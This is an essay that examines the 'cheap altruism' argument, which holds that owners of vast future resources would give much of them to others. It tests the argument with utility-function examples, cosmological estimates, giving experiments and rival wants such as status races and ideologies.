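# Cheap altruism and the value of a future of vast abundance

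## The argument and where it came from

The cheap altruism argument concerns the very long-term future and draws on ethics and elementary economics. According to the argument, whoever comes to control astronomically large resources will soon run out of things to want for themselves, so even a weak desire to help others would lead them to do an enormous amount of good. Writers have offered versions of it since the early 2010s as a reason to expect the future to go well. However, satisfying a weak desire to harm others would take just as few resources, and satisfying a weak desire to outdo them might too.

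Call the *owner* any person, group, state or AI that decides what happens to a large stock of future resources. The argument then runs:

1. Future owners will have astronomically large resources.
2. An owner's personal wants will take only a small part of them. What remains, once further spending on personal needs and comforts brings almost nothing, is the *surplus*.
3. Most owners will care at least a little about others. This is *weak altruism*: a preference for others' good that is real but small beside the owner's other wants.
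4. So a large amount will go to others' good.

Line 4 doesn't strictly follow from the three premises. It also needs the assumption that the owner won't use up the whole surplus on other things first. "A large amount" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a lot in absolute terms or a large share of the total. A millionth of a vast fortune is a lot in absolute terms but a tiny share. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the absolute reading, which requires very little kindness from anyone if the total is big enough.

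### How big the total is

*The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the physical limit on what we could reach. The expansion of space is speeding up, so nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach some galaxies, even at the speed of light. The boundary of the reachable region is currently 16.5 billion light years away. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those astronomers can see, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in total.

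One millionth of that is 20,000 galaxies, which contain 10¹⁵ stars at the low end, or more than 100,000 for each person alive today. Ord puts the starlight of the whole region at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. A millionth of that starlight is a thousand times the output of the Milky Way and roughly 3 × 10²⁷ times the power humanity now uses.

These figures are upper bounds, and real owners might get far less. Spacecraft that averaged a tenth of light speed would get a tenth as far in every direction and so reach only a thousandth of the volume, which would cut a one-millionth share from 20,000 galaxies to 20. About 98% of the matter is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord doubts that anyone could use most of it. His figures also leave out alien civilisations, which might have got there first.

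Ord also assumes that the density of dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Recent measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which tracks how the universe has expanded, lean towards dark energy that changes over time. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) cautions that they don't yet allow a decisive conclusion. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, see the open problem as how to tell new physics from systematic error. Ord thinks some kinds of changing dark energy would leave his results roughly unchanged, while others would make the far future remarkably different.

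None of this seems likely to make premise 1 fail, though. Owners who never left the Milky Way would still have about 100 billion times the Sun's output, and a millionth of that is the output of 100,000 Suns.

There is also no rush. About three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies slip out of reach every year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total. An owner who was unsure what is good for others could therefore spend a very long time finding out.

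### The economics, for people who have not done any

*Marginal utility* is how much more satisfied an owner becomes from one more unit of spending on something. Five pounds spent on an umbrella has high marginal utility for a commuter caught in a downpour.

A good has *diminishing returns* when each additional unit satisfies a want less than the one before. For example, a second pillow makes a bed more comfortable, but a seventh adds little.

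A *satiable preference* is a want that a limited amount of resources can meet almost completely. Thirst is satiable because a few glasses of water quench it, and owning a reservoir would not quench it any further.

With a *linear preference* the billionth unit counts as much as the first. Take somebody who wants stray dogs to have homes. If she cares about the dogs, the five-hundredth dog matters exactly as much as the first did. (If what she wants is to feel like a kind person, one dog may be plenty, and her preference is satiable after all. Premise 3 leaves open which of these two women the typical owner resembles, and a good deal hangs on it.)

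*Expected value* is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in 200 of a £100 hamper has an expected value of 50p. The concept matters here because nobody knows who the owners will be. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the eventual owner gives a tenth of everything to others, and that otherwise the owner gives a millionth. The expected share given is then about a thousandth, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance of a generous owner. With the same numbers for cruelty, nearly all the expected harm would come from the small chance of a cruel owner.

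*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, states the argument more tightly. Most people have both self-interested and altruistic preferences. Returns on the self-interested ones typically diminish fast, while returns on the altruistic ones diminish slowly or not at all. When resources are scarce, the self-interested wants come first. Past some level of wealth, another unit spent on others brings more satisfaction than another unit spent on oneself, so the extra money goes to others. An owner who is rich enough will want to spend almost everything that way, however weak the altruism was to begin with. This claim is about the share of wealth spent on others as well as the absolute amount, so it is much stronger than line 4 requires.

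### The mirror image

Nothing in the reasoning depends on the faint wish being a nice one. So:

1. Future owners will have astronomically large resources.
2. An owner's personal wants will take only a small part of them.
3. Some owners will have a little *spite* (a preference for others' harm for its own sake), or *indifference* (they give no weight to what their actions do to others), or a rival want, such as status or an ideology, that can absorb any quantity of resources.
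4. So a large amount will go to hurting others, or to activities that hurt them as a side effect, or to things that do them no good.

These three substitutions affect the argument differently. Spite is the true mirror image of altruism. It leaves the original conclusion intact but adds a harm to weigh against the good. A rival want undermines the conclusion itself, because it uses up the surplus before any goes to altruism. Forethought imagines owners who want more and more shrines to their own image, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. Such an owner may wish everybody well and still never use any of the surplus to help them.

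Indifference fits the pattern least well because it isn't a want, so nobody spends resources on it. But if an owner's other projects cause suffering, bigger projects cause more of it, and an indifferent owner won't give up even a trivial amount of resources to stop it.

The argument and its reflection would cancel out if the two versions of premise 3 were equally true, but there is some reason to think that they aren't. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) notes that some people are vegan and a larger number pay extra for animal products that they believe involve less cruelty, while he knows of no large group who pay extra for more cruelty. One reader answered that history is full of needless sadism, including torture for religious reasons, and that modern Western morals are the anomaly. West replied that the cases he could think of looked more like a desire for power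 than a desire for suffering as such.

Evidence that people say they would pay extra settles less than it seems to, because the number who would pay doesn't measure how much harm the others could do. Another of West's readers imagined people who want to play a character in a realistic historical or fantasy world, and who take the easy route and fill it with conscious characters. The reader pointed out that, with enough computing power, a very small fraction of people doing this could create an astronomical amount of suffering. They could do so without spite if they were rich and didn't think about it much.

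### A short history

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman considered the worry that civilisations bent on pure expansion would beat civilisations that cared about happy lives to all the resources. He argued that they would have little or no advantage, because a caring civilisation can expand just as fast and turn to welfare afterwards, and the instructions to do so weigh almost nothing. The discussion that followed included an idea much closer to cheap altruism, that people like to create happiness when it takes few resources and would give up a tiny amount more to make up for the harm they do.

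The following February, Paul Christiano, later known for his work on AI safety, asked in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) where the value in a good future would come from. He distinguished two pictures that he kept running into. In one, people whose lives are morally valuable want the best for themselves, bargain with each other, and so produce a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people in the future hold altruistic values and use their influence to make the world rich and valuable.

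Which picture people believe affects what they do today. Those who believe the bargaining picture will want working governments, efficient markets, and a way to handle side effects on third parties, while those who expect altruists to make the future good will worry about what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them have.

Christiano suspected that altruists would account for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. Self-interested people, he argued, will make a world that suits themselves, but self-interest gives them little reason to create as many happy people as their resources allow, or to ensure that each new generation is made up of beings who can enjoy their lives. The outcome might be an economy that consists almost entirely of automation, with no experiences at all. He was judging by his own values, on which a world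 with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and he acknowledged in *Why might the future be good?* that this part of the case is mostly hand-waving.

The cheap altruism argument falls between Christiano's two pictures. It assumes that people are self-interested, as in the first, but that each has a little of the altruism found in the second. If all owners are equally rich, 1% from each adds up to the same total as everything from one in a hundred. But an owner who cares only a little may not go to the trouble, as a devoted altruist would, of finding out what does the most good. So Christiano's guess about what 1% could achieve doesn't automatically apply to 1% from everyone.

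West's post came four years later. He had thought the future would probably be bad if humanity survived, largely because of factory farming, until an acquaintance changed his mind over lunch in late 2014. The post sets out the acquaintance's case in eight steps. Two of these steps make up the cheap altruism argument: people will generally make some small effort to reduce suffering, and the effort required will shrink as technology improves.

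By 2025, a Forethought essay had presented the argument together with a counterargument. It accepts that if somebody deliberately decides how to use resources, most will go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. But it adds that those preferences may not be altruistic, and that altruistic ones may be aimed at the wrong things. It concludes that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends than at present, but does not claim that most will.

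### Three claims that people run together

The claim that the future will be kind because it will be rich can mean at least three things, and a person can believe any one of them while rejecting the other two.

The numbered premises above form an argument that altruism becomes affordable. The argument is about what an owner chooses to do with a surplus, and it involves no competition between owners. If it holds at all, it could hold for a single dictator who cares a little about others.

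West's main idea, which is separate from the affordability argument, is that **efficient methods happen to be harmless**. West argues that people cause suffering out of laziness, and that better technology will give them a painless option. This would protect victims even if their owner didn't care about them at all. The idea could fail if suffering turned out to be useful for something, but the affordability argument could still hold, since a weakly altruistic owner might pay for the painless method even if it were more expensive.

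The last claim is that **altruists win out over time**. Christiano thought so because patient people, who care about the distant future, will accumulate influence at the expense of the impatient. This mechanism depends on competition over a long time, not on diminishing returns or anyone's surplus. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024), a critique of his post, objects that fanatics are patient too. Forethought argues that if someone makes the major decisions early and they stick, the patient will never have had the chance to pull ahead.

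Confusing these claims leads people to count evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a fall in the price of meat grown without animals supports the claim about efficient methods, but it doesn't help predict whether a rich owner would pay more for such meat if it were more expensive than ordinary meat. Similarly, a family that saves for ten generations has shown that it is patient, but it could want almost anything.

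The claims also concern different benefits. Altruists who became rich, through general abundance or by outlasting everyone else, might fill a galaxy with good lives, whereas harmless methods only remove suffering. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, made this point when he replied to West that if the lazy solutions reduce suffering by doing without conscious beings, they also do without happiness.

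## How a weak preference can come to direct most of a fortune

Suppose an owner has a budget of B units. She spends x units on herself and g on others, so x + g = B. Economists would describe her preferences with a *utility function*, a formula that scores every possible split, with higher scores for the splits she likes better. She chooses the split with the highest score.

She can find it by moving units from personal spending to helping others as long as the next unit would add more to her score there. She stops when the two marginal utilities are equal, or when she has nothing left to move. Because she compares only the uses of the next unit, even a weak preference for helping others can affect how she spends. She may care a million times more about her own dinner than about a stranger's, but once she has eaten, she may still prefer to spend the next unit on the stranger.

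How much she gives depends on how quickly each marginal utility falls as she spends more. In the three formulas below, k is the weight she puts on others.

### Case 1: the wish to help never fades

Suppose her utility is √x + kg, where x is what she spends on herself and g is what she spends on others. Personal spending has diminishing returns. She has to spend four times as much on herself to be twice as satisfied, and the marginal utility of x is 1/(2√x). Her preference for spending on others is linear, so each unit of g adds k to her utility.

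Let k be 0.000001. This is not a generous woman. The first unit she spends on herself adds 1 to her score, and giving it away would have added a millionth. After she has spent a million units on herself, though, the next one adds only 0.0005, which is 500 times what giving it away would add. After a billion units the ratio is down to about 16. The two marginal utilities are equal when 1/(2√x) = k, so her personal spending stops at

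x = 1/(4k²) = 250 billion units.

Others get nothing from the first 250 billion units of her budget and every unit after that. They get 75% of a budget of 10¹² units and 99.975% of a budget of 10¹⁵.

The switch is sudden. Someone who watched her make her first 249 billion would have seen no gifts and had little reason to expect any.

Making her ten times less kind raises the threshold a hundredfold, to 25 trillion, but others still get 97.5% of a budget of 10¹⁵. The price of help matters too. If she cares about results and a new technology lets each unit do ten times as much good, k becomes ten times larger and the threshold drops to 2.5 billion. (The threshold also depends heavily on the square root, which is only an example. With ln x in its place she would stop at 1/k, a mere million units.)

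### Case 2: both wants fade at the same rate

Now suppose her utility is ln x + k ln g. With a logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. The marginal utilities are 1/x and k/g, which are equal when g = kx, so others get the fraction k/(1 + k) of her budget. If k = 0.01, she gives away about 1% of her budget whatever its size, which is about 1 unit out of 100 or about 9.9 trillion out of 10¹⁵.

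Cheaper help won't change how much she gives either. If each unit does ten times as much good, ln g becomes ln(10g), which equals ln 10 + ln g. The extra ln 10 is the same however she splits the money, so she gives exactly what she gave before, though others benefit ten times as much.

Even a tiny fixed share is enough for the cheap altruism argument if the argument's "large amount" means a large absolute amount, but not if it means a large share.

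### Case 3: the wish to help fades faster

Finally, suppose her utility is √x + k ln g. The marginal utilities are equal when 1/(2√x) = k/g, so g = 2k√x. When her budget grows a hundredfold, her gift grows only about tenfold, so the share she gives falls to about a tenth of what it was.

| Budget | Case 1: √x + kg, k = 0.000001 | Case 2: ln x + k ln g, k = 0.01 | Case 3: √x + k ln g, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
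| 10⁶ | nothing | 9,900 (1%) | 20 (0.002%) |
| 10⁹ | nothing | 9.9 million (1%) | 632 (0.00006%) |
| 10¹² | 750 billion (75%) | 9.9 billion (1%) | 20,000 (0.000002%) |
| 10¹⁵ | 999.75 trillion (99.975%) | 9.9 trillion (1%) | 632,000 (0.00000006%) |

The linear altruist seems the least generous of the three at a budget of a million, but at 10¹⁵ she gives away about a hundred times as much as the woman who always gives 1%.

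In Case 3, caring more raises the percentage the owner gives at every level of wealth, but that percentage still shrinks as she gets richer. If k rises from 0.01 to 1,000, she gives 0.2% of a fortune of 10¹² and 0.006% of a fortune of 10¹⁵.

### What the weakness of a preference does

In all three cases, the marginal utility of spending x on oneself can be written as x^(−s), and that of spending g on others as k × g^(−t), where k is a constant. The exponents s and t measure how fast marginal utility falls as spending rises. They are 0 for a linear preference, ½ for a square root (up to a constant factor) and 1 for a logarithm. As the owner's wealth grows without limit, the share going to others approaches 100% if t is smaller than s, stays fixed if they are equal, and approaches zero if t is larger.

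So the argument depends on which want fades more slowly, which k doesn't affect. If altruism fades more slowly, its weakness only affects how rich the owner must be before she gives most of her money away.

However, "only" may understate what is required. In this family, the owner splits her budget evenly when she spends k^(−1/(s−t)) on each side. Suppose k is still a millionth and her personal wants fade like a logarithm, so that s = 1. If her altruism is linear, she reaches an even split at a million units on each side. She needs 10¹² on each side if it fades like a square root, and 10⁶⁰ if it fades almost as fast as her personal wants, with t = 0.9.

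No owner will ever have 10⁶⁰ units of anything useful. If one unit is the power an average person uses today, Ord's figures put the starlight of the whole reachable region at about 2 × 10⁴³ units, and an owner who had all of it would give away less than 2%. Altruism that fades only slightly more slowly than self-interest would direct most of a large enough fortune, but the reachable universe is too small to provide one.

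### MacAskill and Moorhouse's version

MacAskill and Moorhouse's abundance argument, in their essay for Forethought, generalizes the linear case. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, writes utility as f(x) + y, where x is self-interested goods, y is altruistic goods, and f is any function with diminishing returns. Economists call this *quasilinear* utility because it is linear in only one of the two goods. Dividing √x + kg by k puts it in this form without changing the owner's choices.

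The essay predicts that the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. In the worked example, the threshold for giving lies within that range. Somebody with 50,000 units who became a million times richer would have 50 billion and give nothing. If she became a billion times richer, she would give away 99.5% of her wealth.

The same change would make her harder to bargain with. Forethought points out that an owner with quasilinear utility might be content today with a deal that gave her the goods she quickly gets enough of, whereas a very rich owner wants each additional unit of resources as much as the last.

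MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for preferences under which each additional unit matters more than the last. They doubt whether the preferences that prevail will be altruistic, partly because of how billionaires behave now.

Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and the $50 billion is a rough estimate that assumes billionaires gave in proportion to their share of that group's wealth, which is around a quarter. MacAskill treats the 6% as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth wouldn't raise the altruistic share by much.

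I think "weak" is right, or even generous.

The linear altruist gives nothing until she reaches her threshold, so her failure to give before then doesn't show what she'll do afterward. If she gives anything at all, she has reached the threshold and will give away every further unit. A billionaire who gives 6% year after year while adding to his personal comforts is therefore not a linear altruist. The average could still come from a few people who have reached the threshold and many who haven't.

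The 6% figure also doesn't reflect why billionaires keep the rest. They reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill puts gifts at perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. If they are saving to give later, 6% understates their altruism. But Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, concludes that the richest households save as if they wanted wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings. If so, their surplus is already going toward a desire that competes with altruism.

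The three cases also predict different changes in giving as income rises, which economists have estimated. When income rises by 10%, gifts should rise by 10% if both wants fade at the same rate, by about 5% in Case 3, and by 13% for a linear altruist with 10¹² units. Andreoni (2007) reports in *Charitable Giving* that most estimates before 1995 were between 4% and 8%, which looks like altruism that fades faster than self-interest, although later work left the true figure unsettled. A 10% rise in wealth goes with a rise of about 15% in charitable bequests. That looks more like the linear altruist, but bequests are paid only after donors can no longer spend the money on themselves.

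### Why altruism might fade slowly

Altruism can be linear because each person an owner helps matters as much as those she has already helped, just as the five-hundredth stray dog matters as much as the first.

This holds only while there are more people to help. An owner of many galaxies might run out of them, because she could give everyone alive all they could use and still have nearly all her galaxies left. To keep giving, she would have to care about creating new happy people as well as helping existing ones, as Christiano does in *Why might the future be good?*. Many kind people don't care about creating new people, so they would have no altruistic use for the galaxies that remained.

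### Why it might fade quickly

A giver may also want to have done her part. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni 1990) lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a *warm glow*, the satisfaction a donor gets from giving itself, among the motives for giving. Someone who gives for the warm glow cares how much of the help came from her, while a pure altruist cares only about how much help people receive.

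Economists took up the idea because models of pure altruism predicted giving badly. If a government taxes a pure altruist a dollar and gives it to her favourite charity, she should cut her own gift by a dollar, since she cares only about the charity's total. This effect is called complete *crowd-out*. The models also predict that in a large country almost everyone will leave the giving to others. Yet nearly 70% of American households report giving to charity, as Andreoni notes, and most field studies find that crowd-out is small.

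Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested this on 108 students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens and could put some into a fund that paid all three members. In one version, each student had to contribute two tokens. Students who cared only about the payoffs should have cut their voluntary contributions by the same amount. The average cut was about 1.4 tokens, a crowd-out of 71.5%, and Andreoni took the shortfall as a sign that people get some private benefit from contributing.

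A later experiment found much less warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered fire damage. The participant could give money through the Red Cross to buy the child books, and only the experimenters also contributed. When the experimenters contributed little, moving a dollar from the participant's budget to the book fund reduced the participant's gift by 97 cents. When they contributed a lot, the same transfer reduced the gift by 82 cents. On average, the estimated weight on warm glow was less than a twentieth of the weight on altruism, and warm glow alone motivated only 9% of participants.

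This is good evidence that people can care about the child rather than about their own role, at least in that setting. (The researchers don't extend it to every kind of charity.) It isn't evidence that their altruism is linear, because one child can use only so many books. In fact, the formula that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues use to illustrate their theory has a logarithm for each motive:

(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

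Here G is everything the charity receives, g is the donor's own gift, and α and β are the weights on altruism and warm glow. If the owner is the only donor, G equals g and the formula reduces to Case 2. She then gives the fraction α + β of her budget however rich she is. Even with no warm glow (β = 0), she would still give the fixed share α.

Warm glow does make it more likely that the value of further giving fades fast, though. A person who wants to have done her part can reach a point where she has done it, which makes her motive a satiable preference, although for some people a bigger gift might always produce a bigger glow. A satiable motive can be modelled by changing the altruistic term to 1 − e^(−g), which can never exceed 1 and gets 99% of the way there after five units. An owner with utility √x + 1 − e^(−g) gives about 14.5 units out of 10¹² and about 18 out of 10¹⁵, so a thousandfold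 increase in her wealth raises her gift by only about 3.5 units.

Great wealth might weaken the warm glow of giving in another way. In Evren and Minardi's (2011) model, a person who feels this glow values the freedom to be selfish, even when she plans not to use it. An owner with no personal use for her spare galaxies may not much value the freedom to keep them. It is hard to guess whether she would still feel good about giving one away.

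Real owners could easily have both motives, and the mixture behaves differently from either alone. Consider √x + ln g + kg, with k again at a millionth. With a budget of a billion, this owner gives about 67,500 units, compared with about 63,000 without the linear term. An economist studying her would attribute nearly all of her giving to the logarithmic term, whose pull fades as she gives more, and might reasonably drop the linear term from the model. But with a budget of 10¹⁵ she gives away more than 99.97%, almost entirely because of the linear term. Any other linear want would have the same advantage, and if its k were even slightly larger, all of that money would go to it instead.

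## Other wants that never run out

Suppose an owner gives a galaxy of monuments a score of 51 and a galaxy of happy strangers a score of 49, and both wants are linear. She has met her personal needs and has 1,000 galaxies left. Filling them all with monuments scores 51,000, splitting them evenly scores 50,000, and filling them all with strangers scores 49,000. Each galaxy she gives to strangers instead of monuments lowers her total by two points, so she gives them none, even though she cares about them 96% as much as she cares about monuments.

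If both wants had diminishing returns, she would give the strangers almost half of her galaxies. Their share would be 48% if the value of each want grew with the square root of the galaxies spent on it, and 49% if it grew with the logarithm.

For this owner, the cheap altruism argument fails even in its modest form, which requires only that a large absolute amount go to altruism. It would succeed if each extra galaxy of strangers mattered less to her than the last. If the value of monuments stayed linear but h galaxies of strangers scored 49 ln h, she would give strangers 49/51 of a galaxy, because beyond that point more space would add more value as monuments. She would give them the same amount whether she owned 1,000 galaxies or all 20 billion. That is a negligible share of her fortune, but an average galaxy has 50 billion stars even at the low end of Ord's figures. Altruism that doesn't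 diminish in this way can lead an owner to give strangers most of a fortune, but it can also lead her to give them nothing.

A small improvement in technology could reverse the outcome. If it let 5% more happy strangers live in each galaxy, their score would rise to 51.45 and they would get all 1,000 galaxies.

She might also be able to serve both wants at once. If an inhabited monument park were nine-tenths as good as a galaxy of only monuments and nine-tenths as good as a galaxy of only strangers, it would score 90, far more than either. Forethought calls such a use a "hybrid good", and doubts that hybrids achieve much when each want is very specific.

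Few people seem this single-minded. Most people who love two things almost equally divide their time and money between them, which suggests that each want weakens as it is satisfied or that they value balance for its own sake. The all-or-nothing result requires value to grow in strict proportion to resources, and nobody has observed how people choose when the resources are as large as galaxies.

### Years, copies and collections

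A purely self-interested want can be linear too. In Forethought's examples, one person wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and another wants 2,000 identical blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000.

The person who wants to live longer would compete much less for the surplus than the one who wants copies. Someone who lives at today's average rate of energy use takes a negligible share of the reachable region's starlight, and living longer doesn't raise that share. She leaves nearly all of it free unless she also wants a grander life. The wish for copies has no such limit, because each additional copy would use more energy.

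However, an altruist may not mind losing to the copies. For somebody with Christiano's values, a galaxy of blissful copies is a galaxy of happy people, and it hardly matters that their creator made them out of vanity. (It would matter to anyone who thinks that the thousandth identical life adds little.)

Collecting looks less useful to others. In a forum post on the Forethought essay, Will MacAskill imagines people who collect galaxies like stamps. Collectors often prize a complete set, so this want could grow stronger as they satisfy it. Suppose a collection of m galaxies scores 0.001m² points, while each galaxy given to strangers still scores 49. An owner of 1,000 galaxies would get 1,000 points for keeping them and 49,000 for giving them all to strangers, so she would give them away. Above 49,000 galaxies, collecting scores higher. With 20 billion, it scores about 400,000 times as much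 as giving, so she would keep them all, although everyone knew her as an altruist.

A great deal then depends on what she does with her collection. If she only wants to hold the title to each galaxy, strangers could live there, as tenants live in a building someone else owns, but if she wants her galaxies untouched, they stay empty.

### Having more than a rival

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes made a prediction much like premise 2. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting the need lifts them above others. He thought people might soon meet their absolute needs well enough to turn to non-economic purposes. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

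Suppose two owners, Ana and Boris, each want ten more galaxies of monuments than the other has, and each minds being behind more than they care about strangers. If Ana fills ten galaxies, Boris needs twenty to be ten ahead, and once he has them, Ana needs thirty. If each owns 1,000 galaxies, they both end up filling all 1,000 with monuments, which leaves them level and leaves nothing for strangers. The same happens if each owns a million.

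Ana would have stopped at ten if nobody had competed with her. Her want becomes unlimited only because Boris has the same want.

Unequal wealth changes the result. If Ana owned 1,500 galaxies and Boris 1,000, she would stop at 1,010 and have 490 to spare, because he could never catch her. A sole ruler of the universe would have no rival at all, so a desire to be ahead would take up very little of the surplus. (That is an odd advantage of dictatorship, and probably not one that outweighs the rest.)

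*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) analyses a larger contest in which people care about their rank in the consumption of one status good. In equilibrium, when nobody can do better by changing only their own spending, everyone spends more on the good than is efficient. When the society gets richer, almost everyone spends even more on it, and anyone whose own income hasn't changed is worse off because their neighbours have more. This result comes from a model rather than from measurements of real people, but it is the opposite of the effect abundance is supposed to have in the cheap altruism argument.

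Abundance can't satisfy two people who both want to be a fixed distance ahead of each other, but it can satisfy a desire for a share of public attention. Suppose Ana and Boris each receive attention in proportion to their share of all the monuments. Each would get one point of satisfaction from having all the attention, and a millionth of a point from each unit of resources given to strangers. They would each stop at 250,000 units of monuments, because giving away the next unit would satisfy them more than building with it. If each had 10¹⁵ units, nearly everything would go to strangers.

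Rivals might also compete to be generous. If Ana and Boris each wanted to fill ten more galaxies with happy strangers than the other, the same race would lead them to fill every galaxy they had this way. The economist Robin Hanson notes in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that successful strategies for influencing the future sometimes include altruism, but usually to assert prestige or to reach deals that benefit both sides. Owners seeking prestige would help strangers only as long as other people admired them for it.

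### Faiths and causes

A missionary can have a linear preference for converts. If she believes that each soul she saves is infinitely precious, or only as precious as the last, no fortune is large enough to satisfy her. A political movement that wants every inhabited world to live by its doctrine has similar reasons to keep spending.

These wants are harder to tell apart from altruism than the wish for monuments is. Someone who builds shrines may know that they do nobody else any good, but the missionary thinks she is helping. Whether she does help depends on what she does to the converts and whether her beliefs are true. An outside observer could easily count all her spending as evidence of kindness.

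Better advice might not change an owner's mind. Forethought compares future owners to politicians, who choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. An owner with a superintelligent AI adviser could likewise ask it to work only from the beliefs she already holds.

Faiths and causes are also rivals, and they already exist, whereas galaxy collecting is only a conjecture about what people might enjoy. Hanson lists religious and ideological recruitment in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* as a fairly clear case of groups accepting short-term losses for long-term gains. These groups teach the young, preach to possible converts and make it hard for members to leave.

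### How outnumbered altruists might be

Forethought's rough guess is that people with altruistic preferences are about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences of any kind as they are in the whole population.

| N | Altruists among everyone | Altruists among people with linear preferences | Rivals with linear preferences per altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
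| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 99,999 |

If all the altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that about one person in ten has a linear preference of some kind, whatever N is. If N is 1,000, among 1,000 people one would be an altruist, 99 would want something else without limit, and 900 would value each additional gain less than the last.

If all 1,000 were equally rich and kept what they had, the altruist would control 0.1% of the resources. For her share to reach 1%, she and the other 99 would need to acquire the resources that the 900 don't much want. Whether they could do so depends on how owners trade with one another.

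MacAskill and Moorhouse use a factor of ten because they think very few people today have wants on a cosmic scale, and altruistically minded people are unusually likely to have them. They give two reasons why this advantage might shrink. People who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may become more likely to adopt linear views, and great wealth shifts people towards whichever of their wants fades most slowly, including selfish ones. If everybody ended up with a linear preference, altruists would be no more common among people with that preference than in the general population.

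An owner who scores monuments at 51 and strangers at 49 belongs with the monument-builders in this count, despite all her goodwill.

Even 10 in N may overstate the prospects of any particular moral view. Altruists disagree widely about what is good, and Forethought is ultimately interested in how much would go to the correct view. If altruists split into ten equal camps that want incompatible things, each camp again makes up only 1 in N of the people with linear preferences.

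### Whether competition favours the patient

These proportions could change if some kinds of owner increase their holdings faster than others. Christiano claims that competition rewards patience, contrary to the common assumption that it rewards selfishness.

He begins by arguing that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. The altruist won't stop to help people while her rival takes everything. She will expand as her rival does, and the two will behave differently only when they start using their resources.

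Christiano gives two explanations for why history doesn't look like this. First, animals don't plan towards distant goals, so evolution could make them expand only by giving them immediate drives that happened to have that effect. Second, values are hard to pass on accurately. Parents can't choose what their children will care about, and a foundation has to hire from the general population, so its aims drift towards those of its staff. Both obstacles would disappear if people could build successors that plan well and share their values exactly.

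After that, influence should pass to whoever cares most about the distant future. Suppose two investors each earn 5% a year. One reinvests all of it, and the other spends enough that his wealth grows by only 3%. If the first starts with a ten-thousandth of the second's wealth, she overtakes him in about 480 years. Christiano expected similar effects in politics and in family size. He also expected long-term values to resemble people's stated moral views. He guessed that a mixture of those views would be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of ten, and probably not by a factor of 1,000.

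Hanson's explanation of current impatience partly supports this. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he points out that a child carries only half of a parent's genes, which gives the parent a reason to discount the future by about a factor of two per generation. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is about 2.8% a year. An owner who could leave everything to an exact copy would lose this reason for impatience.

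### Shulman's two civilisations

Shulman argues that altruistic plans would barely slow an owner's expansion. He imagines two neighbours that begin to colonise an otherwise empty region of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to use star systems to create large numbers of rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

The Locusts and the Eudaimonians both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs an AI to run it, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Eudaimonians must also include an instruction to create happy lives later, which might add one part in a billion to the data. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow travel by about one part in a trillion. By the time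 the Locusts had covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, a gap that would matter far less than the uneven spacing of the stars.

The expansion of space limits how far either side can go, so that delay stays too small to matter. In an endless universe, it would eventually let the faster probes get ahead of the slower ones and surround them.

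The Locusts' real advantage might be their willingness to dismantle a whole solar system to send the next probe off slightly faster. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do so too in the early stages, when the extra speed gains them more resources than it uses, and would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out. Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

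Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion seems safe enough, since an error of a factor of a million would make little difference. But an instruction to build shrines is no more of a burden to carry than an instruction to create happy lives. If he is right, expansion would weed out neither altruists nor their rivals, and the mix of values would stay much the same.

### Hanson's reply and the problem of fanatics

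Hanson's bleaker prediction in *On Evolved Values* is that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants. Humans have a muddle of habits and desires that led to children in past environments. He argues that a creature that directly wanted descendants would be better at working out how to get them when environments vary and change. He expects this of both artificial and biological descendants. He also expects it under a world government, whether democratic or autocratic, because selection would then reward whoever was best at winning the government's favour.

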